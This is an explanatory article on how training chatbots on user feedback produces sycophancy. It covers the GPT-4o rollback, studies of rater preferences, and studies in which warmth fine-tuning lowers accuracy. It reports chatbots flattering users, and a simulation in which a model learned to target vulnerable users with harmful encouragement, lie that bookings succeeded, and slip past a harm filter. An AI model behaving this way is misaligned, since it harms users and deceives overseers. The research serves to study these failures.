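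Each of the two options also combines several qualities. "Friendly" is grouped with "casual" and "humorous", so someone who wants kindness without jokes fits neither description. The sample is also narrow, because it consists of people who found a free version of ChatGPT on a website for AI developers in 2023 and 2024. If many of them came for help with essays, code or business letters, most would look formal, whatever they might want from a chatbot when lonely or upset.

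### Why users explain so little

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, asked why people who give good feedback to each other give such poor feedback to chatbots. They interviewed 16 users and identified four barriers, each of which involves both the chatbot and the user:

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Gives up or starts a new chat |
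| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking them |
| Communication | Apologises but asks no questions | Struggles to explain the fault |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Writes something like "try again" |

One participant said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it." Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. Others fixed the problem themselves or switched to another chatbot. These failures leave no complaint in the record, so RLHI can't use them for its rewrites.

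Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, an interface for GPT-4o. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, undo a step, or open a panel where the model asks questions about a vague complaint. Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The average message grew from 242 characters to 585, though some of the extra length may be quoted text, since the system added each highlighted passage to the user's message. The share that coders considered clearly worded rose from 78% to 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some messages were still as brief as "Need one more version".

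Participants were about equally satisfied with the texts they produced in FeedbackGPT (3.91 out of 5) and ChatGPT (3.87). Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The participants came mainly from technology companies and universities, and all already knew how to use chatbots, so the general public might use the extra features less. Sharma and colleagues propose training models on the highlights and comments but haven't tested this. More specific comments should at least reduce the guesswork in rewriting a reply, and a comment attached to one sentence would show which part was at fault.

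### Consent to share and consent to be profiled

WildChat's users chose to share their conversations, but the data include information about their location and their hashed (scrambled) IP addresses. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses the hashed addresses to group conversations by user. This could combine several people who share a connection into one persona, or split one person who uses several connections into multiple personas.

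A persona also reveals more than a single conversation does. Someone who asks for a few recipes and letters may not expect a developer to link those requests and draw conclusions about their character. Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations could leak private information and amplify biases, and ask others to use their method only for research. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance whenever developers learn from users' conversations. Jin and colleagues' method requires access to each user's past messages, and they mention privacy-preserving personalisation only as future work.

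## GPT-4o and warm models: when training rewards pleasing replies

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 500 million a week.

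### The release and the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed the change. One person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called the fault "a big story" and said several journalists had already contacted him about it.

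Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out on 29 April and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later, with much more detail and less certainty about the cause.

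### What OpenAI changed, and what it suspects

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

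OpenAI can report all of this as fact because it describes the company's own work, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is more tentative. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and it calls the whole diagnosis an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In neither explanation does OpenAI give the weights of the signals or report retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have helped show how much each contributed.

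An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

honest = 0.6 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.4 + 0.5w.

With w at 0.15, the honest reply leads 0.555 to 0.475. Suppose a second new signal also has a weight of 0.15 and gives each reply the same score as the first signal does. A developer who tested either signal alone would see the honest reply win, but with both signals the combined weight is 0.30 and the flattering reply leads 0.55 to 0.51.

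### Why the tests missed it

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

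OpenAI had good figures, but a few people were uneasy about the update. It released the update because users in the trial had responded positively, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI doesn't discuss a weakness in the A/B test. Its A/B tests count thumbs ratings among their measures, and the new model had been trained on such ratings, so it should do well on the test whether or not its advice has improved.

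OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over faults in behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first explanation, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and let users choose among several default personalities. Choosing a personality may help people who dislike gushing replies, but people who enjoy flattery could choose one that flatters them more.

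### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers suspected that human feedback could reward pleasing replies well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset by describing each pair of replies with 23 features and fitting a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from them. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons held back from fitting, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

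That result doesn't separate good agreement from bad. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a helpful chatbot agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply supported it. They applied this method to HH, votes from users of the comparison website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

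The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. HH raters favoured agreement mostly where it was appropriate. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally reward flattery. They add that the choice of raters and the instructions given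 to them affect the result.

But training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency, as in the example of Sparrow and scientists' names. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the HH comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that initially chose the more agreeable reply half the time would end up choosing it about 97% of the time. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that the replies differ in nothing else and that training reaches the optimum. Even so, a reward model trained mostly on examples of justified agreement could learn to reward agreement in general, a risk that Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise.

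Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the verdicts of a judge model whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that suppressed the same values. The team had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

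Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also examines the example answers that developers use in ordinary fine-tuning, which comes before any comparison of replies. The warmth experiments described below produced sycophantic models by fine-tuning alone.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

Chatbot Arena's voters saw two replies before choosing, but most people who press a thumbs-up button have seen only one, and it may have been about a quarrel they were in. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of advice affects people and how they rate it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

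They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, the average approval rate was 47%, but this rate counts only replies that clearly approve or clearly disapprove. Typically, only about 1,430 replies counted, so explicit approval made up roughly a tenth of all replies.

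Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one that did not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported the third experiment and one of the other two in a preprint with the same title.

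The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales:

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

So people rated advice more highly when it made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and some described it as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

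The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, no outsider judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The effects on intentions were also much smaller in the live chats than in the imagined disputes.

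Still, the results show why ratings are a poor guide to this kind of advice. Users rate a reply while they are still pleased to have support. If a user then refuses to apologise and loses a friend, the developer's data include the thumbs-up but not the lost friendship.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Average ratings can also hide that a model has learned to treat a few vulnerable users badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation), which needs only a positive or negative rating of each conversation, whereas DPO needs pairs of replies. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

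In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training, even though it started from a model with safety training. In another setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users usually rated it badly when it admitted the error.

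Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also divided the simulated therapy users into a vulnerable group, which rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group that did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main experiment, that information implied that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result holds without such an explicit cue.

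Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot mistreats all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find two bad ones on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after the harmful training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

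The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add safety data, including Anthropic's HH comparisons, to the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved scores on the standard tests. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them in ways a filter would classify as harmless, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

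Training can teach a model to target certain users even if nobody intends it. If some users reward a behaviour and the model can distinguish them from others, it gets the highest average rating by treating them differently. Paid raters are less likely to be targeted, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply. Methods that describe each user to the model, such as RLHI with its personas, supply the information needed for targeting.

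All the evidence comes from simulations, and Williams and colleagues concede that one setting, in which users had good experiences after harmful choices, was unrealistic. The experiments show that such ratings can teach a chatbot to target people, but they don't measure how many real users would give those ratings.

### Training models to be warm

GPT-4o's update changed several things at once, so it can't show whether a friendly manner makes a model less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations people had had with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies, without using raters or a reward model.

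The researchers checked that the models had become warmer by measuring how much more likely each reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models warmer.

The models then answered questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Errors rose in all four subjects, by between 4.9 points for general knowledge and 8.6 points for medicine. For example, most models call the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack a hoax, but according to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response". The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, so the increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably describe particular models and conditions.

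The researchers also extended each question with a sentence about the user's feelings, their attitude to the chatbot or the importance of the answer. In some versions, the user suggested a wrong answer as well.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
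| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users' anger or happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were therefore least reliable with users who were unhappy or already mistaken. In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the new data, which could explain the warm models' errors. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the original models' to 3 points above. They made fewer errors than the warm models in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

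The warm models largely kept their general abilities. Apart from one drop in the smallest model's scores, they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes, since the researchers checked only 50 of the warm replies by hand. This is less likely because training on the cold replies did little harm. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most factual errors introduced by the first rewriting should have carried over.

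It is less clear which part of "warmth" reduced accuracy. The rewriting instructions asked for a casual, friendly tone, reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. The cold instructions removed all of these together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The cause may have been the habit of validating people, with the friendly tone contributing little.

Instructing the original models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may use methods that better balance warmth and accuracy, and that messages combining sadness with a factual question may be rare.

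### Kindness without agreement

Warmth can be useful. A pupil close to giving up on algebra may keep going if the tutor points out the mistake kindly, and someone who has just been bereaved may not want a list of bullet points. A chatbot can also disagree warmly. Telling the sourdough owner "Don't throw it out, it's only hungry" corrects their fear and comforts them.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the distinction. In one, they varied the tone of advice separately from its content, so some participants read criticism in a warm, human-like style and others read support in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but content had a large effect. This suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without misleading people, and that making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would not fix the sycophancy.

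Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They call it an open question whether either approach would preserve both qualities. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with judges, even values chosen for their tendency to encourage sycophancy raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 points. This suggests that a reward for empathy need not overwhelm everything else, at least in one small model.

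Which replies raters compare should matter too. A developer could separate warmth from accuracy by asking raters to compare a warm, correct reply with a warm, wrong one, which isolates accuracy, and with a blunt, correct one, which isolates tone. The developer could also make accuracy a threshold, like safety in LaMDA, and have the chatbot send the warmest reply that passes. This requires a reliable check of accuracy, which is available for algebra but seldom for questions about a quarrel between friends.

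### Measuring sycophancy

Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have begun to report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. Anthropic's cards from later that year include sycophancy among the faults examined in automated audits, in which one model talks to the chatbot and another grades the conversation.

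All such scores depend on what counts as sycophantic. Simple tests count how often a model agrees with a user or abandons a correct answer under pressure, so a chatbot could do well on some of them by contradicting everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader first assigns the user's claim to a category, such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to check. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval, and marks it as a failure only if the claim called for a challenge and the reply didn't provide one. The grader agreed with human verdicts on 92% of 299 examples. Those verdicts came from three of the paper's authors, so people with other views on moral questions might agree with the grader less.

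What comes before a message can also affect how sycophantic the reply is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models with and without information about the user, using 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Placing a user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user, whereas a long analytical text slightly lowered it. These results give some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. They also mean that a test without user history can underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is with the people who use it most.
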